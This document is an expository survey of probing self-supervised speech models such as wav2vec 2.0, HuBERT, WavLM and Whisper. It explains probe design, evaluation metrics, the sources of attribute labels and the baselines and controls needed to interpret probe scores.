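# Probing Speech Models with Human-Named Attributes

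## Speech models, their internal vectors and the idea of a probe

A speech model is a neural network that turns recorded audio into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. Engineers build speech recognisers and speaker-identification systems on top of these vectors. The model learns to produce the numbers during training, and nobody decides what each one stands for. People, by contrast, describe speech with named attributes, such as whether a sound is voiced or nasal, whether a voice is high or low, or whether a speaker is angry. Probing means training a small predictor, called a probe, to predict one of these attributes from the model's vectors. If the probe succeeds on recordings that were not used to train it, the vectors contain enough information to predict the attribute. Researchers disagree about how much more a probe's success shows.

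### From one second of audio to a stack of vectors

wav2vec 2.0 (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) is a convenient example because HuBERT and WavLM copy most of its layout. It takes the raw waveform as input, sampled 16,000 times per second. The first part of the network is a convolutional encoder, seven layers of short filters that slide along the signal. The filters of the first layer move in steps of 5 and those of the other six in steps of 2, so the encoder produces one vector for every 320 samples (5 × 2⁶), or every 20 milliseconds. Each vector draws on a window of 400 samples (25 milliseconds), so neighbouring windows overlap by 5 milliseconds. Because the filters need a full window at the edges, exactly one second of speech gives 49 vectors rather than 50.

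Each vector corresponds to a short stretch of audio called a frame. A phone, a single speech sound such as [b] or [s], usually covers several frames.

The 49 vectors then pass through a Transformer, a stack of layers in which each layer recomputes every frame's vector from a weighted mixture of the vectors of all frames. The smaller version of wav2vec 2.0 has 12 layers with 768 numbers per frame, and the larger version has 24 layers with 1,024 numbers per frame. The vector a layer produces for a frame is called an activation. One second of speech produces about 450,000 activation values in the smaller model and 1.2 million in the larger one.

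A frame's activation can contain information from outside its own 25 milliseconds of audio. Mohamed, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning*, distinguish localized vectors, which depend on a short piece of the input, from contextualized ones, which depend on a long stretch or all of it. The convolutional encoder produces localized vectors and the Transformer contextualized ones. When a probe predicts "voiced" from a frame's activation in the middle of the network, the evidence may come from a neighbouring vowel or from what the model has inferred about the word.

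*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI that starts from a spectrogram. The spectrogram gives the energy in 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds, and a convolution with a step of two then widens the spacing to the same 20 milliseconds. Whisper takes audio in 30-second segments, so its encoder handles 1,500 frames at a time. A second Transformer, the decoder, writes the text.

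### What the training rewards

During training, wav2vec 2.0 hides about 49% of the frames, in spans that average 299 milliseconds, and puts one learned filler vector in their place. For each hidden frame the Transformer has to pick out the right answer, a discretised version of what the encoder produced there, from 101 candidates. The loss for a hidden frame t is

L = −log [ exp(sim(c_t, q_t)/κ) / Σ exp(sim(c_t, q)/κ) ]

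where c_t is the Transformer's output, q_t the right answer, sim the cosine similarity and κ a constant set to 0.1; the sum runs over all 101 candidates. The 100 wrong candidates come from other hidden frames of the same utterance. They share the speaker and the recording conditions with the right answer, so knowing who is talking does not by itself rule any of them out.

*HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) replaces this choice among candidates with classification. It first sorts all frames into 100 groups by k-means clustering, using 39 standard measurements of the short-term spectrum, and trains the network to predict the group number of each hidden frame. It then clusters that network's sixth-layer activations into 500 groups and trains again on the new labels. Training uses no transcripts. *WavLM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) keeps the prediction of cluster labels but mixes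 noise or a second utterance into less than half of some recordings, and trains the network to predict the labels of the original speech. The network now has to distinguish the main speaker from the other one, so information about the voice is directly useful.

Whisper needs text for training because it learns to produce the transcripts that accompany 680,000 hours of internet audio and, for part of that audio, an English translation.

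| Model | Layers × numbers per frame | Hours of audio | What the network predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 12 × 768 or 24 × 1,024 | 960 or 53,200 | the hidden frame, among 101 candidates |
| HuBERT | the same two sizes, and 48 × 1,280 | 960 or 60,000 | the cluster label of the hidden frame |
| WavLM | 12 × 768 or 24 × 1,024 | up to 94,000 | the cluster label, despite added noise or speech |
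| Whisper (encoder) | from 4 × 384 to 32 × 1,280 | 680,000, with transcripts | text |

*Overview of Speaker Modeling and Its Applications* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a speaker embedding as a single fixed-length vector for a whole recording. Ideally, two recordings of the same person give more similar vectors than recordings of two different people, whatever the words, noise or microphone. The network combines many frames into one vector by averaging over time, or by joining the average to the standard deviation. The resulting vector has no time axis, and training encourages the network to discard what the person said.

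### Fitting a probe

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, formally defines a probe. A model f has already learned some task from its own dataset. For an input x, its layer l produces the activation h = f_l(x). The probe is a second function, g, that learns to map h to a property z from another dataset labeled with z. The weights of f stay frozen while the probe is trained. If they changed, as in fine-tuning, a good score would reflect what the model can learn with more training rather than what it already encodes.

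For an attribute with categories, the simplest probe has the form that Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, use:

predicted probabilities = softmax(Wh + b)

The matrix W has one row of weights for each category, b is a vector of offsets, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. Fitting means choosing W and b to minimise the cross-entropy, the average of minus the log of the probability given to the correct label. This is a convex problem, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. For an attribute measured as a number, such as pitch in hertz, the counterpart is ridge regression, which picks w and b to minimise

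Σ (z_i − w·h_i − b)² + α‖w‖²

where α sets the penalty on large weights. In both cases the score that counts is the one on held-out examples.

Some attributes apply to a moment and others to a whole recording, and studies handle this in different ways. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) uses single frames. It takes up to 15 non-silent frames from each utterance and labels each one with what holds at that instant, including attributes that hold throughout, such as the speaker's name. *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (Chiu, Fung and colleagues, 2025) averages the activations over all frames of an utterance, which is called pooling. Pooling suits gender or emotion, but it loses the order of the frames and blurs brief events.

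These choices affect probe scores considerably. For speaker identity in the small wav2vec 2.0, Shen and colleagues report 94.5% at the best layer and Chiu and colleagues 84.5%. The two teams used different recordings, probes and measures of accuracy, so we can't infer anything about the model from the gap. A probe score is informative mainly when compared with other scores from the same set-up.

The most common comparison of that kind is between layers. Researchers fit a separate probe to each layer and plot score against depth. Anyone who reports the best layer should choose it on data other than the final test set, because the maximum of a dozen noisy scores is biased upwards. Chiu and colleagues choose it on a validation set of 23,603 utterances, but their test set has only 200. At an accuracy of 90%, the sampling error is roughly four percentage points either way, which is larger than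 many of the differences between the models they compare.

Probes also vary in size. On a 768-number activation, a linear probe for three categories has 2,307 adjustable weights, while the probe used by Chiu and colleagues, with a hidden layer of 500 units, has about 386,000. A bigger probe can find patterns that a linear one misses. It can also work out the attribute itself from simpler information in the activations, in which case the score describes the probe rather than the speech model. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) lists this among the objections to large probes, along with the amount of data they need. Belinkov describes the opposing view that a probe should estimate how much information the activations contain and should therefore be as powerful as possible. The dispute is partly about what a probe should measure. Control tasks, which give the probe arbitrary labels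 to learn, were an attempt to settle it by experiment.

### Reading the score

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, needs to be compared with a baseline, usually the score of a predictor that always names the most frequent category. In the corpus that Chiu and colleagues use, 16% of the recordings are emotional and the rest are labelled "neutral". If the test set has the same make-up, a probe that always answers "neutral" is right at least 84% of the time. Their probes reach between 88.5% and 94% on emotion, which looks much less impressive against that baseline.

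Two other measures guard against this. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy within each category, so a probe that always answered "neutral" would score 12.5% on the eight emotion labels. Macro-F1 calculates the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's predictions for a category that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds) for each category, then averages the results. Both measures give rare categories the same weight as common ones.

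The standard measure for numerical attributes is R² = 1 − SS_res/SS_tot, where SS_res is the sum of the probe's squared errors and SS_tot is the sum of the true values' squared deviations from their mean. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the mean. R² can be negative on held-out data. Some studies avoid R² by dividing a continuous quantity into bands. Chiu and colleagues sort pitch, tempo and energy into high, normal and low, which makes the attributes easier to compare but, as they acknowledge, loses detail.

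### Where the method came from

The earliest work that Belinkov counts as probing dates from 2015 and concerns text. Two groups trained classifiers to recover grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) used the name "diagnostic classifier" in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process*, which extended their 2016 study. They trained a small recurrent network on spelled-out sums, such as "ten minus (five plus three)", which it read one word at a time. The network might have kept a running total, or finished each bracket first and stored the intermediate results. The two procedures require different numbers in memory at each step, so the researchers fitted a linear predictor for each. The predictions for the running total correlated with their targets at 0.95, and those for the bracket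 method at 0.52. They kept the predictor linear because they wanted it to read out a value rather than compute it.

That experiment tested a theory of what the network does. Most later probing experiments use a property of the input as the label and test only whether it can be recovered from the network's internal vectors.

Alain and Bengio introduced the word "probe" in work on image classifiers, and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, a well-known image model, the probe's error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. A layer computed from the one before it cannot contain more information about the picture (the data processing inequality), so they attribute the improvement to depth making information easier to use. They illustrate this with a photograph of a lion printed beside the same kind of data as hexadecimal code, where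 a person can readily use only the photograph. Similarly, whatever a recording reveals about voicing or pitch is already in the waveform, and a probe on layer 8 of a speech model measures how accessible that information has become there.

*Analyzing Hidden Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Belinkov and Glass, 2017) is an early probing study of speech recognition. Belinkov and Glass froze DeepSpeech2, a recogniser that learns to output letters and never receives phone labels, and ran it on recordings with hand-marked phones. They then trained a classifier with one hidden layer to assign each frame to one of 60 phones. All layers beat the 7.25% accuracy that comes from always answering [s]. Accuracy rose through the first recurrent layers and dropped after the fifth. A linear probe scored lower but showed similar trends across layers. A lighter version of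 the recogniser made more transcription errors than DeepSpeech2 (a word error rate of 15% against 12%), but probe accuracy was higher at its best recurrent layer than at DeepSpeech2's best (37.8% against 33.7%).

Belinkov, Ali and Glass (2019), in *Analyzing Phonetic and Graphemic Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, added letters and articulatory features to the list of attributes. Researchers began probing speaker embeddings at about the same time as speech recognisers. Wang, Qian and Yu (2017), in *What Does the Speaker Embedding Encode?*, tested three kinds of embedding for the speaker's identity and gender, and also for speaking rate, the text spoken and the recording channel, which a perfect speaker embedding would ignore. *Frame-level speaker embeddings for text-independent speaker recognition* (2018) examined frame-level vectors from each hidden layer of a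 speaker recogniser and found that they separated broad classes of sounds better than individual phonemes.

### Present, prominent or used

A high score on held-out data is evidence that the attribute is present in the activations in a form that type of probe can recover. A low score is weaker evidence that the attribute is absent, because a different probe or more data might have succeeded. A high score still needs checking against the same network with random weights, because probes trained on that network's activations often score fairly well too.

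A probe's accuracy shows how well an attribute can be recovered from a model's activations, but not how prominent the attribute is, meaning how much of the variation in the activations it accounts for. In the experiments of Shen and colleagues, a probe on wav2vec 2.0 recovers the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the phone with 70.3%. They argue that this doesn't show that the model represents speakers more strongly than phones, because the two figures don't measure shares of a common quantity. Suppose one of the 768 numbers in an activation is slightly above zero for voiced frames and slightly below for unvoiced ones, while the other 767 vary widely for other reasons. A linear probe could reach 100% accuracy on voicing even though voicing would account for almost none of the variation. To measure prominence, Shen and colleagues reverse the regression and predict the activations from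 the attributes.

Belinkov's most serious criticism is that a probe doesn't show whether the model uses the attribute. The probe and the model learn separately, and nothing in the procedure connects what the probe finds with what the model outputs. He describes an experiment in which he, Ravichander and Hovy trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes recovered the property anyway. Lovering and colleagues, whom he also cites, provide some evidence on the other side. They found that models tend to behave in line with properties that are easy to extract, but this is still a correlation. A recogniser might carry the speaker's identity through all its layers as a by-product and write the same transcript without it. Testing this requires removing or altering the attribute in the activations and checking whether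 the transcript changes.

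## The named attributes and where their labels come from

A probe's training labels have to come from outside the speech model. An attribute set is a fixed list of properties to label, chosen before anyone examines the model. Most probing work on speech uses one of five kinds of attribute set.

| Attribute set | Size | Example | Who or what determines the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phonological features | 21 to 24 features | [b] is +voice | a theory, applied to a transcript |
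| Articulator positions | 12 channels | height of the tongue tip | a sensor |
| Acoustic descriptors | 88 values | average pitch | a formula |
| Speaker traits and prosody levels | 2 to 16 categories each | over 60; low pitch | a corpus record, or a threshold |
| Timbre and voice quality | 18 to 25 words | bright, creaky | listeners |

A probe's score depends partly on which properties the attribute set covers, how finely it distinguishes them, and how many errors its labels contain.

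### Phonological features

Phonologists describe each phone as a bundle of features. Mortensen, Littell and colleagues (2016), in *PanPhon*, present a database that gives 5,395 speech sounds a value on each of 21 features. The value is + if the feature is present, − if it is absent and 0 if it does not apply. The entries for [p] and [b], both made by closing the lips, look like this:

| Group | [p] | [b] |
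|---|---|---|
| Major class | −syllabic, −sonorant, +consonantal, −continuant | −syllabic, −sonorant, +consonantal, −continuant |
| Larynx | **−voice**, −spread glottis, −constricted glottis | **+voice**, −spread glottis, −constricted glottis |
| Place | +anterior, −coronal, 0 distributed, +labial | +anterior, −coronal, 0 distributed, +labial |
| Tongue body | −high, −low, −back | −high, −low, −back |
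| Manner | −nasal, −lateral, −delayed release, 0 strident | −nasal, −lateral, −delayed release, 0 strident |
| Other | −round, 0 tense, −long | −round, 0 tense, −long |

Only the voice feature differs, which marks whether the vocal folds vibrate. "Distributed" describes the shape of a constriction made with the tip or blade of the tongue, so it has no value for a sound made with the lips.

To label a recording, a researcher needs a transcript that marks where each phone starts and ends. Every frame inside a [b] then receives the 21 values for [b], regardless of how that frame sounds. English speakers often begin a word-initial [b] before their vocal folds start to vibrate, but those frames are still labeled +voice. A probe that detected vibration perfectly would therefore get these frames wrong and score lower on them than a probe that only identified the phone.

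Researchers also have to decide how to handle the zeros. *Probing in the Wild* (Shang, Weng and colleagues, 2026), a study of Mandarin sub-dialects, keeps all three values as categories. A probe for "distributed" can then get part of its score by distinguishing tongue-tip sounds from all others. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, replace each feature with two yes-or-no columns, one for + and one for −, so a zero becomes "no" in both.

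Mortensen and colleagues took their features from a survey of the phonological literature and did not aim for the most advanced theory. Newer theories arrange features in hierarchies, which do not fit into a flat list, and some phonologists deny that a universal inventory of features exists. A high score for "coronal" therefore shows that a probe can recover a distinction linguists find useful, but not that linguists divide up speech sounds in the right way.

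The table has also changed over time. Mortensen's (2025) documentation for *panphon 0.22.2* lists 22 features, with one added for clicks, and *Cross-Linguistic Distinctive-Feature Constraints on Segmental Triphones* (2026) describes vectors of 24. CLTS, a catalogue that links transcription systems, counts 6,454 sounds in the PanPhon data file. Individual values can differ too. The documentation's worked example gives [s] a 0 for "strident" (noisy friction), but Shang and colleagues print a +. Since [s] is a textbook strident sound, anyone comparing two "strident" scores should first check which phones had which value.

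### Articulator positions

Electromagnetic articulography uses a magnetic field to track small sensors attached to parts of the mouth while a person talks. *Coding Speech through Vocal Tract Kinematics* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists the six usual sensor positions: upper lip, lower lip, lower incisor (which moves with the jaw), and the tip, blade and back of the tongue. Each sensor gives a horizontal and a vertical position, which makes 12 channels. One widely used corpus, MNGU0, has 200 readings per second, and Cho and colleagues reduce these to 50 to match the model's 20-millisecond frames. The probe is a regression with the 12 channels as targets.

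These labels involve no theory of phones, and they capture things that a transcript leaves out. For example, the tongue's position for the same consonant differs before "ee" and before "oo", and the sensors record the difference. But the usual set has no sensor on the larynx, and the lips close for both [b] and [p], so the 12 channels contain little that separates the two sounds. Cho and colleagues add pitch and loudness, both computed from the audio, to supply some of the missing information about the voice source.

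The procedure is expensive, and the corpora are small. MNGU0 has 75 minutes of one person reading newspapers aloud. MOCHA has seven speakers with about 27 minutes each, and HPRC has eight with about 59 minutes each. Together they contain roughly 12 hours of speech from 16 people, which is a very small sample for claims about speakers in general.

Sensor placement also varies with the speaker's anatomy, so a raw coordinate from one person means little for another. Cho and colleagues align speakers with a linear transformation and rescale each channel within each utterance to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. A high value for the tongue tip is then high only relative to the rest of that utterance, and the label no longer contains the absolute position.

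### Acoustic descriptors

Acoustic descriptors are quantities that a program calculates from the waveform. A common set is eGeMAPS, the extended Geneva Minimalistic Acoustic Parameter Set, which Florian Eyben and colleagues published in 2016 for research on voice and emotion. It starts from 25 measurements that change over time. Most of its 88 values are the averages of these measurements over a recording or their coefficients of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). The rest include percentiles of pitch and loudness and a few measures of timing.

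The fundamental frequency, or F0, is the number of times per second that the vocal folds open and close, and listeners hear it as pitch. eGeMAPS expresses it in semitones above 27.5 Hz:

pitch in semitones = 12 · log₂(F0 / 27.5)

A voice at 110 Hz is at 24 and one at 220 Hz, an octave higher, is at 36.

Jitter measures how irregular the vibration is. If T₁, T₂, … are the lengths of successive cycles, then

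jitter = mean of |Tᵢ − Tᵢ₋₁| / mean of Tᵢ

Cycles of 8.0, 8.1 and 7.9 milliseconds differ by 0.1 and 0.2, so jitter is 0.15/8.0, or about 1.9%. Shimmer is the corresponding measure for the strength of successive cycles, in decibels. The harmonics-to-noise ratio compares the energy in the repeating part of the signal with the energy in the rest:

HNR = 10 · log₁₀(periodic energy / noise energy)

The harmonics-to-noise ratio is 0 decibels when the periodic and noise parts of the voice are equally strong, and 20 decibels when the periodic part is a hundred times stronger. Breathy and hoarse voices tend to have low values.

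Formants are the resonances of the throat and mouth. The first, F1, falls as the tongue rises, and the second, F2, falls as the tongue moves back. Choi and colleagues therefore use F1 to check the feature "high" and F2 to check "back". A set of acoustic attributes can thus overlap heavily with a set of phonological ones, even though their names differ.

Labels computed by a formula are repeatable, but they depend on settings that someone has to choose. Meza, Ferrer and Riera (2026), in *Unsupervised Approaches for Global Prosodic Embedding Extraction*, compute loudness by the eGeMAPS recipe. They cut the audio into overlapping 20-millisecond windows, measure the energy in 26 frequency bands, weight each band by the sensitivity of human hearing, take cube roots and add the results. For F0, they first search a wide range and then narrow it to suit the speaker, because pitch trackers sometimes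 report half or double the true value.

Unvoiced sounds such as [p] have no F0. Meza and colleagues fill these gaps in the F0 curve with straight lines on a logarithmic scale. That suits a model of intonation, but a frame-level probe trained on the filled curve would be learning to predict an invented F0 value during each [p].

### Speaker traits and prosody levels

The large speaker-attribute study by Chiu, Fung and colleagues took its labels from TextrolSpeech, a corpus that pairs recordings with written descriptions of speaking style. The corpus labels emotion, gender, pitch, tempo and energy. The gender labels come from corpus records. Pitch, tempo and energy each have three levels, set by applying thresholds to measurements.

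Feng, Lee and colleagues (2025) merge more than 15 English-language datasets under one labelling scheme in *Vox-Profile*. The scheme covers two sexes, three age bands, 16 accents, nine categories of emotion and five kinds of disfluency, among other traits. They call predicting a person's exact age ill-posed, because listeners judge age in broad intervals. The age bands are under 30, 30 to 60 and over 60, because voices stay fairly stable through the adult decades and change more noticeably from about 60.

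They don't label accents by nationality, because nobody can reliably infer it from speech. They group many non-native accents by the family of the speaker's first language, so Russian and Polish speakers share the label "Slavic". Finnish speakers go into "Other" because the datasets contain too few of them. A probe for "Other" would have to find a feature shared by the speakers in that group, and there may not be one.

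In Vox-Profile, the age and sex labels come from information about the speaker, while the emotion labels come from annotators who listened to podcast clips. The 25 words for voice quality come from another corpus, ParaSpeechCaps, where people also annotated by ear. If a model scores differently on age and emotion, that may be partly because one set of labels is more reliable than the other.

### Listeners' words for voices

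Timbre is what distinguishes two voices of equal pitch, loudness and duration. It has no agreed unit, so researchers rely on people's judgements. *Voice Timbre Attribute Detection with Compact and Interpretable Training-Free Acoustic Parameters* (Chiu, Xiao et al., 2026) uses a list of 18 descriptors, including bright, thin, coarse, magnetic, muddy and hoarse. Speech experts compared pairs of speakers of the same gender and judged which voice had more of a given quality. Listeners can judge which of two voices is brighter more consistently than whether a single voice is bright, because the latter depends on each listener's own standard.

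The dataset contains 6,038 such comparisons among 101 speakers. "Bright" accounts for 17.1% of the annotations and "husky", which applies only to men, for 0.59%. If those percentages refer to the 6,038 comparisons, "husky" has about 36 judgements. The training set has 136,316 pairs of recordings because each judgement about two speakers is applied to many pairs of their recordings, so the extra pairs contain no new judgements.

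Some researchers replace the listener with a formula. Dhamyal and Singh (2024), in *Objective Measurements of Voice Quality*, cover 24 qualities, among them breathiness, creakiness and nasality, using the same kinds of measurement as eGeMAPS. Each score is a weighted sum:

quality = (1/Z) Σ cⱼ wⱼ (vⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ

Here vⱼ is one acoustic measurement, and μⱼ and σⱼ are its mean and standard deviation in a reference corpus of 3,805 speakers. The sign cⱼ shows whether earlier studies found a positive or negative correlation between the measurement and the quality, and wⱼ is 0.25, 0.75 or 1 depending on how strong that correlation was. Z is the number of measurements in the sum, which is 21 for breathiness.

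To test the formulas, Dhamyal and Singh collected labelled clips from the web, paired each with a clip that lacked the labelled quality, and counted how often the formula ranked the labelled clip higher. The formula for nasality did so in 81% of pairs, breathiness in 62%, creakiness in 53% and yawniness in 39%, where guessing would give 50%. The clips were few and some had background music, so a poor result may come from the formula or from the clips. Still, a probe trained on the formula's "creaky" labels would learn something quite different from one trained on the uploaders' labels.

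In *Lost in Phonation*, Lameris, Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues (2025) instead synthesise the same sentences in modal (ordinary), breathy and creaky voice, plus a version that becomes creaky towards the end. One of the settings is H1–H2, the difference in level between the two lowest harmonics, which they move three standard deviations above the corpus average for breathy voice and two below for creaky. The labels therefore describe what they did to the signal. They also control pitch and duration. It remains an assumption that natural creak sounds like this.

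### Cutting a scale into levels

If a corpus labels pitch below 140 Hz as low and above 190 Hz as high, recordings at 139 and 141 Hz get different labels, while recordings at 141 and 189 Hz get the same one. A probe whose pitch estimate is off by 3 Hz can mislabel a recording near a cut-off, but not one at 165 Hz. Its accuracy therefore depends on how many recordings lie near the cut-offs, as well as on what the activations contain.

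The baseline also depends on the cut-offs. It is 33% if they divide the corpus into equal thirds and 70% if 70% of recordings fall into "normal".

Coarse labels also let a probe succeed for the wrong reason. Most men's voices would fall below 140 Hz and most women's above 190 Hz, so a probe that had only picked up the speaker's sex would look like a fairly good pitch probe. A regression on F0 would expose part of the problem, because predictions based on sex alone would miss the variation within each sex. Feng and colleagues divide ages at 30 and 60, which has similar drawbacks, but they at least have evidence about voices to justify those boundaries.

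### Absolute and relative pitch

If a speaker with a median pitch of 110 Hz and another with a median of 220 Hz both say a word at 165 Hz, the two words have the same absolute pitch. Relative to each speaker's median, the first word is 7 semitones up (12 · log₂(165/110) ≈ 7) and may sound excited, while the second is 5 semitones down (12 · log₂(165/220) ≈ −5) and may sound subdued. If each speaker instead talks 2 semitones above their own median, they get the same relative label even though their absolute labels, about 123 and 247 Hz, are an octave apart.

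Whether the label is absolute pitch or pitch relative to the speaker's median can decide the result. Suppose two speakers with median pitches of 110 and 220 Hz each provide half the recordings, and pitch varies symmetrically around each median with a standard deviation of 20 Hz. A probe that used only the speaker's identity could predict 110 or 220 Hz every time. Its mean squared error would be 20² = 400, against a total variance of 55² + 20² = 3,425, which gives an R² of 0.88. A probe with the same information would have an R² of 0 on relative pitch.

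Published descriptions do not always make it obvious whether pitch is absolute or relative to the speaker. Meza and colleagues adapt the pitch tracker's search range to each speaker, but they normalise the resulting values with one mean and standard deviation for the whole training set, so a low-voiced speaker still has low values. Relative pitch requires enough recordings of each speaker to estimate a median, and if a speaker appears only in angry recordings, subtracting the median removes some of the effect of the anger.

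### Labels made by another neural network

Few languages have recordings with hand-marked phones, and most of those recordings are of careful speech. Shang and colleagues therefore ran Allosaurus, a recogniser meant to handle phones from any language, on unlabelled Mandarin recordings and looked up its output in PanPhon. This gave them about 80,000 labelled frames without a human transcriber.

The probe in such a set-up learns to predict the recogniser's labels, whether or not they are correct. If a tenth of the labels for a two-way feature were wrong at random, a probe that recovered the truth perfectly would score 90%. Systematic errors can instead raise the score. If a recogniser always writes [p] for a certain kind of [b], the probe can learn that pattern and score higher by reproducing the wrong labels.

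Shang and colleagues found that probes did better on Beijing speech for some features, and they considered whether this was because the recogniser was more accurate there. They argue that a weak recogniser should have hurt all features about equally, whereas only some showed the gap. This isn't fully convincing, because recognisers confuse some phones far more than others, and the authors concede that errors may be uneven across sub-dialects. They recommend hand-labelling a small sample in future work, which would show directly whether recogniser accuracy explains the gap.

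Some other labels also come from networks, though less obviously. Dhamyal and Singh use a trained model to estimate their acoustic measurements. Cho and colleagues infer articulator positions for new speakers with a linear map from WavLM's ninth layer. Using those positions as labels to probe WavLM would test the model against its own output.

### Disagreement between listeners

When the label is an opinion, disagreement between listeners limits the score a probe can reach. If each listener independently matches the consensus on 85% of clips in a two-way judgement, two listeners agree with each other on 0.85² + 0.15², or about 75%, of the clips. A probe that predicted the consensus perfectly would score only 85% against any one listener's labels. Without a figure for agreement, readers can't tell whether a probe at 80% is close to the limit or well below it.

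Averaging over several listeners reduces random disagreement, but it also hides real differences of opinion. Feng and colleagues preserve some of these differences by training their emotion system to predict the whole distribution of annotators' answers. Chiu, Xiao and colleagues treat the expert labels as ground truth, so their accuracy figures measure agreement with those experts. Social impressions are even harder to label. Lameris and colleagues cite research in which the same participants described creaky voices as vain and uninterested but also as sophisticated and cool. Probing for creak makes sense as long as the label refers to the vibration of the vocal folds, but a label such as "authoritative", from the ParaSpeechCaps list, depends much more on who is listening.

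### Attributes missing from the set

Researchers can probe only for the attributes on their list, and only if the recordings contain enough examples. Choi and colleagues wanted to test all 21 PanPhon features. They required at least 50 occurrences of each phone, which cut a 95-language dataset from 567 phones to 57, and they needed sets of four phones with matching feature differences. Neither of their datasets had such a set for "consonantal" or "constricted glottis", so they tested the other 19 features and left these two unscored.

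Other gaps come from the design of the set. The timbre comparisons pair men with men and women with women, so they give no direct evidence of whether a man's voice is brighter than a woman's. PanPhon leaves out tone because Mortensen and colleagues built it around individual sounds, and a tone can span several of them. In Mandarin, a syllable's pitch pattern distinguishes one word from another. A speech model could separate the Mandarin tones perfectly, and no PanPhon feature would record it.

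## Baselines and controls for a probe score

Suppose a linear probe on one layer of a speech model separates voiced from unvoiced frames with 92% accuracy. The model may have learned something about voicing in training, but the score could have other explanations. Most frames in the test set may be voiced, or voicing may be easy to detect from the spectrum without any model. A probe on a network with random weights might score as well. The probe itself may have learned most of the distinction, or the same speakers may appear in its training and test data. Researchers have a separate control for each of these possibilities. The conclusions these controls support depend on what it means for a model to "encode" an attribute.

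### What "encodes" can mean

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, define probing as estimating the mutual information between an attribute T and the activations R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before anyone looks at the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly, but a probe's expected cross-entropy on new data can't be lower than it. Therefore

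I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy of the probe

If half the frames are voiced, the entropy of the voicing label, H(T), is 1 bit. If a probe has a cross-entropy of 0.3 bits, the activations contain at least about 0.7 bits of information about voicing. A better probe brings the estimate closer to the true value. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex it is.

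This definition has an awkward consequence. The data processing inequality, which Alain and Bengio applied to the layers of a network, also applies to the step from the audio X to the activations:

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; X)

Pimentel and colleagues argue that the activations of BERT, a model of written text, contain as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. If no two sentences produce identical activations, someone could in principle recover the sentence from the activations, and with it everything the sentence reveals about grammar. The same would hold for a randomly initialised BERT. They say that looking for syntax in these activations is nonsensical under their definition of probing, because the answer is known in advance.

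"The model encodes voicing" therefore has to mean that the model makes voicing easier to extract than it was in the audio. Pimentel and colleagues accept this reading but point out that ease of extraction is hard to define. One definition is V-information, which *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) applies to linear probes. V is the family of probes the researcher allows, and each entropy becomes the lowest cross-entropy that any probe in the family can reach:

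I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

V-information never exceeds the mutual information, but it can rise from one layer to the next because a layer can convert information that a linear probe can't use into a form that it can. Any claim about V-information has to specify the family of probes.

Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, show the difference on XLS-R, a multilingual relative of wav2vec 2.0 with 24 layers. They cut single words out of recordings in six languages, averaged the activations over each word and trained probes to tell 76 words apart. The linear probe's estimate of the information peaked in the middle layers and then fell. When they treated all the layers above the one under study as part of the probe and trained those too, the estimates were higher at every layer. A probe with one hidden layer of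 1,000 units gave estimates in between. The later layers therefore still contained information about the words, but in a form that the linear probe couldn't use. The peak also shrank when the researchers kept only frequent words, and it did not appear when they probed for 99 phonemes. A peak at layer 12 thus depends on the type of probe and the choice of labels as well as on the layer itself.

Accuracy is only a rough guide to any of these quantities because it ignores the probe's confidence. Suppose two probes are both right on 90% of a balanced two-way task. If the first always gives its answer a probability of 0.9, its cross-entropy is 0.47 bits, which implies at least 0.53 bits of information. If the second always gives its answer a probability of 0.6, this lower bound is 0.20 bits. Choi, Jung and Watanabe found a small discrepancy of this kind in the early layers of XLS-R, where the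 fine-tuned probe had a higher information estimate than the linear probe but slightly lower accuracy.

### The majority class and the input features

The majority baseline can be part of the score itself. Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, report the relative error reduction:

(error of the majority answer − error of the probe) / error of the majority answer

Chiu and colleagues report emotion accuracies of 88.5% and 94%. Relative to a majority baseline of 84%, these are error reductions of about 28% and 62%. The second reduction is more than twice the first, although the accuracies differ by only 5.5 percentage points.

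A second baseline is the same probe trained on a conventional description of the audio. Common choices are a spectrogram, which Whisper also takes as its input, and MFCCs (Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients), which summarise the shape of the spectrum in a dozen or so numbers, often together with their rates of change. If a linear probe detects voicing as well from 40 spectral values as from 768 activation values, the model has not made voicing any easier for a linear probe to detect.

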